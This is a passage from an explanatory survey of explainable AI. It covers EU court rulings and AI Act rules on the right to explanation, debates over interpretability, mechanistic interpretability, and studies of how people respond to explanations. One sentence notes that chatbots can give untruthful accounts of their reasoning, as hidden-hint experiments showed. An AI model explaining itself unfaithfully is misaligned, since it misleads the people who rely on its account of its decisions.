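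SCHUFA calculated the score but a lender made the decision, so it was not obvious that Article 22 applied. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that, under the ruling, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that it decided nothing, while the lender might not have known how the score was calculated. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

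The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically. A consumer-law blog post, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), notes that her credit score was good. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the company went to court, arguing that this information was a trade secret.

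According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision. Another court then asked an expert what information CK should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

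On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position are entitled to an explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organization must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending an algorithm is not enough, because most people wouldn't understand it. If the organization believes the information includes a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

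The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not require it.

The right comes from Article 15, so Selbst and Powles were closer to the eventual answer than Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. However, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that scholars still disagree about whether the GDPR gives a full right to explanation or a very limited right to be informed. Researchers also still cite the wrong provision. For example, the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that Article 22 establishes the right.

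CK's case also supports Edwards and Veale. She was still waiting for an adequate explanation of a refusal over €10 a month more than five years after an Austrian court had found in her favor. The Court of Justice's ruling did not end her case either, because that court only interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people an explicit right to explanation. They can obtain from the deployer, the organization that uses the AI system, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

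The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output, even if a human makes the final choice, so it fills the largest gap in the GDPR. In other ways it is narrower than the GDPR. It covers only high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider these harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Explaining the system's role may also reveal less about the model than Article 15 of the GDPR requires. A bank could perhaps satisfy Article 86 by explaining that a low score led an employee to refuse the loan, without explaining why the score was low.

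In late 2026, Article 86 formally applies, but it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027. Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In July, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses until December 2, 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

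The amending law also exempts most high-risk systems already in use by the later date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86, though not the GDPR. In August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a draft law that would amend the GDPR, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

### Did the law drive the research?

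The law did not start the new wave of explanation research. DARPA had planned its program in 2015, and saliency maps date from 2013. LIME came out two years before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, but researchers could read the final text from the spring of 2016, and that June Goodman and Flaxman presented it as an opportunity for computer scientists. Still, engineers needed to find faults in deep networks whatever the law required, and that need alone would probably have produced most of the methods.

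The law had more influence on counterfactual explanations, since Wachter and colleagues developed their version in response to the dispute. Some researchers also took their research question from the GDPR. In *Explanations as Discourse*, Afrashteh, Someh and Davern (2020) assumed that the right announced by Goodman and Flaxman existed and asked how explanations could convey "meaningful information" to customers. They observed that tools like LIME were not designed for this. Many other papers mention the GDPR in their introductions, but that is weak evidence of influence because the researchers might have done the same work anyway.

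*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) seems broadly correct in claiming that attention to the right to an explanation helped get people from different disciplines to discuss how to explain AI decisions, even though many scholars doubt that the right is effective.

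## What do interpretability, explainability and transparency mean?

The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful information about the logic involved", so European judges had to work out what it requires. Researchers have had the same trouble with "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency".

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a logistic regression. The model multiplies each of 300 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of repayment. Every input has a plain meaning, such as the number of late payments last year, and the sign of its weight shows whether it raises or lowers the score. A loan officer can explain any single part of the model. But nobody can keep 300 weights in mind, and at ten seconds per multiplication, checking one applicant's score by hand would take 50 minutes. Whether the model counts as interpretable depends on whether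 a person must be able to understand each part or the whole model at once.

### One word for several properties

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which can give useful information about a model without showing how it works. He then divided transparency into three properties. The bank's model has some of these properties and lacks one:

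| | What it requires | Does the bank's model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulatability** | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | No |
| **Decomposability** | Each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning | Yes |
| **Algorithmic transparency** | People understand the training procedure and can, for example, prove that it reaches a single solution | Yes |
| **Post-hoc explanation** | Someone can extract useful information about the model afterward | Yes, for example by listing the inputs that lowered a score most |

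The answers change if the bank changes the model. Its analysts might improve the predictions by using artificial inputs, such as the debt ratio multiplied by the logarithm of the average account age. The linear model would then lose decomposability but keep its algorithmic transparency. A deep network could work from the raw payment records, which people understand, but nobody could guarantee in advance that its training would succeed. Lipton therefore argued that linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks.

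Rules are not automatically interpretable. Lipton pointed out that a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Doctors could read any of MYCIN's 450 or so rules, but they could hardly have run the whole program in their heads.

A model's weights can be misleading even when they are easy to read. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the model leaves these out and vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, vaccination can appear to raise the risk. A reader who takes that weight as a fact about vaccines will be wrong, even though it correctly describes the model.

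Lipton also found that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and clues about causes. In each case, accuracy on test data did not capture everything people wanted. One model, for instance, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) similarly traces the need for interpretability to problems that people have not fully specified.

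People often consider each other interpretable because they can give reasons for their decisions. Lipton noted that these reasons are only post-hoc explanations, since nobody can inspect the process in the brain, and that they can be false. For example, admissions officers may say they value "leadership" when their decisions are in fact discriminatory. He asked researchers who claim a model is interpretable to say which property they mean and show that the model has it.

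### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses "interpretable" and "explainable" for two competing ways of building a system. An interpretable model is restricted in form so that it is useful to people or consistent with what they know about the subject. "Explainable" machine learning adds a second model to explain a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that courts, hospitals and others making serious decisions should use interpretable models.

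Rudin's central argument is that an explanation may not be faithful to the black box it explains. If it matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which those are. An explanation may also produce the same outputs as the black box in a different way. For example, the news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a risk score used in US bail and parole decisions, with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

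This argument works well against methods such as LIME, which approximate a model, but not against counterfactual explanations, which can be true of a model without reproducing the rest of its behavior. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the most useful one is the one a loan applicant can achieve most easily, and a bank doesn't know whether a particular person would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job.

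*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) also treats faithfulness as the main issue between the two camps. The camps' disagreement affects practice as well as terminology, because it determines whether a developer restricts a model before training it or analyzes it afterward.

Rudin's best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced this rule list from data on people in Broward County, Florida:

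1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

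If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. For example, a list of 3 rules with 34% errors scores 0.37 and a list of 12 rules with 30% errors scores 0.42, so the shorter list is better. There are too many possible lists to check one by one, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

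The list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests, but the list is easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

Still, the comparison is weak evidence that simple models can replace complex ones. COMPAS is a secret formula designed by experts, and Rudin thinks people could probably follow it if the company published it. For complex learned models, she relies on other studies, which found that these models predicted recidivism about as well as interpretable ones.

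The list also predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no prior offenses. Anyone who reads it can see this and object, which is an advantage over COMPAS. But interpretability yields "clarity, not a guarantee" (*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2023), so readers still have to judge whether the rule is fair.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

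DARPA's call for proposals included a chart in which the most accurate kinds of model were the hardest to explain. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and called the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth.

Rudin's evidence comes mainly from data in tables, where each column means something. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition and asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead. It won one of the prizes, and black boxes performed no better on the data.

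Rudin also offered a reason to expect such results. When many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, they form what she calls a large Rashomon set, and a large, varied set probably includes a simple model. The argument does not guarantee that a simple model exists in the set or make one easy to find. It also gives little reason to expect one where some kinds of model do much better than others. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels and sound.

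Rudin's group built deep networks that classify images by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. One network identifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. The network adds up these similarities to choose a species, so the explanation is part of the calculation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a birdwatcher can see that two throats were matched but not which features made them count as similar. In Lipton's terms, only the last stage, which adds up the similarities, is decomposable.

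Interpretable models are even harder to use for language tasks. No short rule list can summarize a contract or answer questions on any subject, so a lawyer who wants a model that can do these things can't simply choose an interpretable one. Lipton warned that using transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term goal of improving care.

The trade-off therefore has to be measured for each task. Rudin proposed that the law could ban black boxes from some high-stakes uses where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This rule seems easier to defend, because it would show courts and hospitals how much accuracy they would give up by choosing an interpretable model. Some developers have followed Rudin's advice without any law.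 *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* cites her in rejecting LIME and SHAP for a model meant to reduce deaths and readmissions after patients leave the hospital.

### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questioned whether people should pursue interpretability at all and disputed the widely held view that machine learning has an important "black box problem." Pedeferri (2021) summarizes her paper under the same title.

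Krishnan first argues that the term "interpretable" is unclear. Defining it as "understandable" leaves open whether people should understand the output, the process that caused it or the reasons that justify it. A causal account may not supply reasons. For example, someone who asks a colleague why she gave an answer wants her reasons, not a description of which neurons fired.

Her other argument is that people want interpretability as a means to other things, such as fairness or reliability, and may have better ways to get them. A bank can compare its refusal rates for men and women with similar finances without understanding its model. Duke's hospital tested the reliability of Sepsis Watch on data from its own patients. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings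 or to help clinicians decide well with it. The philosopher Elanor Taylor takes a similar view of the right to explanation and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

This argument is persuasive when people know what they want and can test for it, but it falls short in the case of the pneumonia model. Tests on past patients would have made the model look good, because the asthma patients in those records had received the extra treatment that protected them. The hospital could have tested for this fault only if someone had thought of it, whereas a doctor who read that asthma lowers the risk would have noticed it at once. A rejected applicant also can't learn from outcomes whether the bank used the wrong salary. Krishnan did not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

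Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, replied that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop defining the term. They argued that deep networks are already explainable, because a complete account of the steps from input to output is an explanation, however long. Greater complexity makes the explanation harder to understand, and interpretation turns it into one that people understand better. On this view, any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding.

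People who call deep networks explainable and people who call them unexplainable disagree mostly about what the word "explainable" means. Both sides can agree that no doctor could use a printout of every calculation a network makes, and calling the printout an explanation would not change what a developer has to build.

### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* defines transparency as concerning what happened in a system, explainability as how the system made a decision, and interpretability as why it made that decision and what the output means to the user. Under this definition, a deep network's credit score could be interpretable if the bank explained what the score meant for the applicant, though it would not be interpretable in Rudin's sense.

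By contrast, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. It defines explainability as the property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behavior, so the same model can be explainable to an engineer but not to a borrower.

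An earlier ISO/IEC draft of the document defines transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its limitations and data sources, to the people concerned. Duke's one-page fact sheet would help make Sepsis Watch transparent in this sense, even though it stated that the program gave doctors no reasons for its scores. Lipton's kind of transparency would require doctors to understand how the model works. The draft also splits the term "black box" into a "closed box", where outsiders can see only the outputs, and an "opaque box", which has no intelligible structure. This distinction would have clarified the argument over COMPAS, where the main obstacle was secrecy.

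The draft's definition of an explanation could affect what companies build, because it allows two kinds. A "rationale" identifies causes that affected the decision, while a "justification" gives enough information to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. A bank could therefore explain a refused loan with convincing reasons even if its model refused the loan for another reason. A regulator who wants faithful explanations has to ask for a rationale and check it against the model.

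### What counts as "mechanistic"

More recent arguments concern mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal computations. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, who first used it publicly in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a particular function, from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt.

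Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest is finding causal mechanisms inside a model. For instance, some language models continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B" because certain components locate an earlier "A" and others pick up what followed it. A broader use covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the term for work by a particular community, many of whose members came from AI safety, and others use it for all interpretability research.

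The last two uses mainly indicate who belongs to which group. Language researchers had studied the insides of models since at least 2016, using methods that the newer community later reinvented. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic, although it is older than the movement. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the label has affected funding and which earlier work people read.

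A more important question is whether a finding needs causal evidence to count as "mechanistic". Suppose a probe can read an applicant's age from the activations of a neural network that scores credit applications. Under the broad definition, this is already a mechanistic finding, but the network may encode age without using it. To show that age affects the score, researchers have to change the activations that represent age and see whether the score changes.

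Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed a strict definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out its four conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes and make predictions that tests could prove wrong. The probe's result fails the third condition, and much of the field's early work would too, because it explained only one link in a chain.

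The field has not settled on this or any other definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to make progress without one by estimating whether two models share an interpretation, without having to state what it is.

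*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines how researchers support their causal language. None of the 10 papers in its first audit had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would establish a cause. Many instead reported test scores, such as how much removing a component reduced performance. A large drop shows that the component matters to the output, but a model may have several routes to the same answer, and the test may reveal only one. Lin and Liu chose those 10 papers deliberately, so the sample isn't representative, but two people found a similar pattern in a second audit of 30 papers. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions and test at least one.

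*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers can confirm that a mechanism helps cause a behavior without being able to change that behavior reliably. A developer who changes a credit model to stop it from using age therefore has to test it again on new applicants.

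## What do the social sciences say a good explanation is?

Most researchers want models that people can understand. Philosophers and psychologists had studied for decades how people explain things to each other, but few AI researchers used their work. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) borrowed a complaint from the software designer Alan Cooper, who compared programmers designing products for themselves instead of their customers to inmates running an asylum. They thought AI researchers were likewise designing explanations for themselves, even though the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge which explanation would help someone who doesn't.

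To check this, they went through the 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They set aside a review of psychological research and five papers that weren't really about explanation. Of the other 17, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, four cited some, and one based its algorithm on such research. They couldn't classify the last paper because they couldn't find an article it cited. Fourteen of the 17 presented something that could be tested, but only four of those included a test on people.

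Miller and colleagues called this survey merely illustrative, and they scored papers strictly. The LIME paper scored zero for its use of social science, although its developers had run several experiments with people. A paper that cited only philosophers would also have scored zero. Still, the result is consistent with a complaint that DARPA's psychologists made later.

### How people explain things to each other

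Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications to show what AI researchers had been missing. The review, which appeared in a journal in 2019, concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social, and that people care more about causes than about probabilities. Its running example is an imaginary program that identifies small animals in photographs from features like these:

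| | Legs | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spider** | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Beetle** | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| **Fly** | 6 | 5 | 2 |

A contrastive explanation tells someone why an outcome occurred rather than the one they expected, which is called the foil. Suppose an entomologist asks why a program labeled a photograph "beetle". If she expected "spider", a good answer is that the animal has six legs. If she expected "fly", that answer is useless because flies also have six legs, and a better one is that the animal has two eyes, whereas a fly has five.

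The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) proposed that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. If a program labels a photograph "beetle" rather than "spider", one can cite the six legs in the photograph, because it doesn't show the eight legs that would have led to "spider". This answer is complete even if nobody knows what else led to the label, whereas explaining "beetle" without comparing it to another label would require every cause. Experiments by psychologists, including Denis Hilton, support the idea that people explain by contrast. In one, people who were asked to explain why a robot belonged to a category concentrated on the features that set the category apart, while people who were only asked to describe the robot listed more features.

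Most of the common XAI outputs ignore the foil. A saliency map for "beetle" highlights the same pixels whatever the entomologist expected. SHAP compares the model's output with its average output, which is probably not the alternative she had in mind. In *Why these Explanations?*, Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) similarly complain that feature attributions show only which inputs mattered and in which direction. Counterfactual explanations come closer to the comparison she wants, because the program that searches for them needs a target outcome, and that target can be the foil.

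The program still has to work out the foil, the alternative the person has in mind, because people often don't state it. Miller suggests using the normal case by default, so a patient diagnosed with glaucoma would learn how she differs from typical patients without it. Some philosophers doubt that every question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and someone who wants to know how the classifier works in general may be asking that kind of question.

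People also select only some of an event's causes when they explain it. Hilton diagrammed a story about a fatal car accident that was only a few paragraphs long, and the diagram contained more than 20 events and 30 causes. People prefer causes that are unusual, recent or deliberate, so they explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both.

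Now suppose the program labels a spider "beetle" because the spider has lost two legs. The training photographs, the lighting and every weight in the model contributed to this result, but the entomologist only needs to hear about the missing legs. A full set of SHAP scores would cover all the features, and MYCIN's traces displayed every clause of a rule. LIME does select, but it keeps the parts of the input that best predict the model's output, whether or not they are unusual or new to the reader.

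Every explanation has to be selective because, as Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, any event has too many causes and background conditions for an explanation to be complete. But selecting only one or two causes may work better for answering a question about a single output than for helping someone learn how a system works. In the music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues, the fullest explanations seemed to work best.

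Hilton described explanation as a conversation in which one person closes a gap in another's knowledge. It should therefore follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: say what you believe to be true, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. People adjust their explanations to their listeners. In one experiment, participants read a police report about a student named George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Participants talked about the circumstances if the listener already knew about George's character, and about his character if the listener already knew the circumstances.

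Most XAI methods give the same explanation to an entomologist and to a child who doesn't know how many legs a beetle has. They may also include too much information. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared when people learned that the facts had been chosen at random, so they had probably assumed that anything they were told must matter. A long list of small feature scores could similarly lead people to give the important ones less weight. A chatbot can adapt to its reader and answer follow-up questions, but it can also break Grice's rule about truth, as the experiments with hidden hints showed.

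Miller's remaining point is that statistics are poor explanations unless they come with a cause. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. By this standard, "94% beetle" is a poor explanation, although it may still help someone decide whether to check the photograph. The point applies less neatly to learned models, because a statistical pattern in the training data can be the actual cause of a model's behavior. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, the entomologist's program says it associates eight legs with spiders because almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were spiders.

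### When a convincing explanation is a bad one

These findings describe which explanations people give and accept. They don't establish that such explanations help anyone judge an AI's output, and some of the preferences are plainly mistakes. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Many people who had figures showing that the combination was more likely still chose the single disease, unless the combination was much more likely.

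Based on such results, Miller suggests that designers who want people to trust a system could rank simplicity, generality and agreement with existing beliefs alongside likelihood or even above it. Miller also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it gets people to act in some positive way. This reasoning is risky because it confuses acceptance with good judgment, as the expert-system experiments did.

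Agreement with prior beliefs is an especially bad guide to an explanation's quality when the model is faulty. LIME's explanation of the misclassified husky was useful because it implausibly pointed to snow, which has nothing to do with being a wolf. An explanation that pointed to the ears and snout would have been more satisfying but would have hidden the problem. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it had been in use. So a developer could improve people's opinion of a classifier just by making its explanations look more human.

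Contrastive answers don't always teach people more. In a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, plain "why" explanations worked better. Lim later found that people use different kinds of explanation for the same purpose. To predict what an app would do in a new situation, for example, some asked "what if" while others tried the situation out and then asked "why". Lim and colleagues agreed with Miller that designers should draw on the social sciences, but thought it unclear how to turn this research into features for a particular decision.

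### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants rated their understanding of 48 things on a seven-point scale, wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell along the way. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives one possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works.

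Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who used SHAP. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a model of 100 decision trees. Red and blue shading showed how much each detail raised or lowered that risk. The designers loosely followed Miller's advice. Participants could compare requests side by side, the table left out negligible effects, and participants could call up new requests or invent their own. But they could not ask the system why one request had scored higher than another.

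Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 did so online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Average self-rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **After seeing predictions without explanations** | not measured | 4.33 |
| **After exploring the explanations** | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| **After writing down how the model works** | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| **After a test with eight questions** | 4.10 | 4.63 |
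| **After seeing their test results** | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. The test asked participants to predict the model's output or pick the riskiest or safest of three requests. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

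The explanations clearly left people overconfident, but the online result differs somewhat from the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil described. Online ratings hardly moved until people saw their scores, and almost anyone would lower a self-rating after getting five of eight questions wrong. The moderated group is better evidence of the illusion, because 19 of the 40 lowered their rating just from trying to write an explanation. Every group saw explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show whether SHAP helped people predict what the model would do.

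The illusion is a problem for any questionnaire that asks people how well they understand a system, including DARPA's satisfaction scale. AI may also make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily ask an AI, and may mistake its shallow explanations for deep ones.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In a social psychology experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. When she said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why she should go first, 93% agreed.

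Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw informative ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a request for age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account."

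| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1–5)** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data** | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **Chose the salad** | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people in each group, these numbers are only weak evidence of an effect. The salad choices may also have another cause, because both kinds of explanation promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. Bad explanations also don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who received plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI, and participants generally preferred their own intuition. The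 results may differ because people are more likely to have opinions about pop songs than about an algorithm for counting calories.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a group that gets empty explanations. If an experiment compares an explanation only with no explanation, researchers can't tell whether the explanation's content had any effect or whether people were just responding to the word "because".

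### Explaining as something the user does

If people overrate what they learn from an explanation, one remedy is to have them work it out themselves. The psychologists on DARPA's team, including Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein, came to this view. Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no picture or sentence is an explanation in itself, because a user still has to make sense of it. They criticized "spoon feeding" users and wanted developers to provide material that helps people explain a system to themselves, which education research had found to be a good way to learn.

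Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller based *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (2020) on abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. An entomologist who sees a program label a spider "beetle" might suspect that the program relies too much on counting legs. She can test this by showing it more spiders with missing legs, and then some with all their legs but an unusual color.

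Klein, Hoffman and Mueller also drew up a scorecard with eight levels of support for this kind of exploration. The lowest level is no explanation, and the second is heat maps and other displays of features. The next levels, in ascending order, are examples of success, general descriptions of how the system works, displays of its reasoning, examples of failure, comparisons between cases, and diagnoses of failures. The scorecard ranks the levels by how much reasoning they support, but Mueller and colleagues don't claim that a higher level always works better.

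Oregon State's experiment with After-Action Review supports the general idea, since following a structured procedure helped people find more of the AI's flaws. But free exploration is not enough, as some of Chromik's participants inferred false rules even though they could change one detail of a loan request at a time and see how the prediction changed. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that gender mattered too. Being tested seems to have helped, as 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group agreed that the procedure had made them better at judging their own understanding.

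Miller's review also describes a drawback of explaining things to oneself. Williams and colleagues taught people to sort examples into categories and asked some of them to explain the categories as they learned. Those people became better at cases that fitted the general pattern but worse at exceptions. A user who has worked out a neat theory of an AI may therefore be least prepared for unusual cases where the theory is wrong.

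## Do people decide better when AI explains itself?

Psychology can suggest what to put in an explanation, but only a test can show whether the explanation improves decisions. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim complained in 2017 that machine-learning researchers mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it." In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, they distinguished three levels of evaluation:

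- Application-grounded evaluation tests the intended users on their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special training, a simpler task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict what a model will do with a new case, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure some property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of rules in a list.

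The wolf and husky test of LIME was human-grounded, while CORELS, which penalizes every extra rule, relies on a functional measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted all three levels of evaluation because experts' time is expensive. But they thought tests without people made most sense for the kinds of models that people had understood in earlier experiments. They left open which substitutes predict success on which real tasks.

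### How often anyone checks

Most explanation research stays at the third level. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

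The true share is probably higher. The search paired "human" and "user" with words like "test", "experiment" and "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". In a survey that Suh and colleagues cite, Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had tested with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Even one in five is low for a field whose central claim is that people can understand its products.

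Some of the 128 tests were also poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. In others, participants did little more than say whether they found the method explainable, or the method was compared with an alternative that contained obvious errors.

### A formula that people could read

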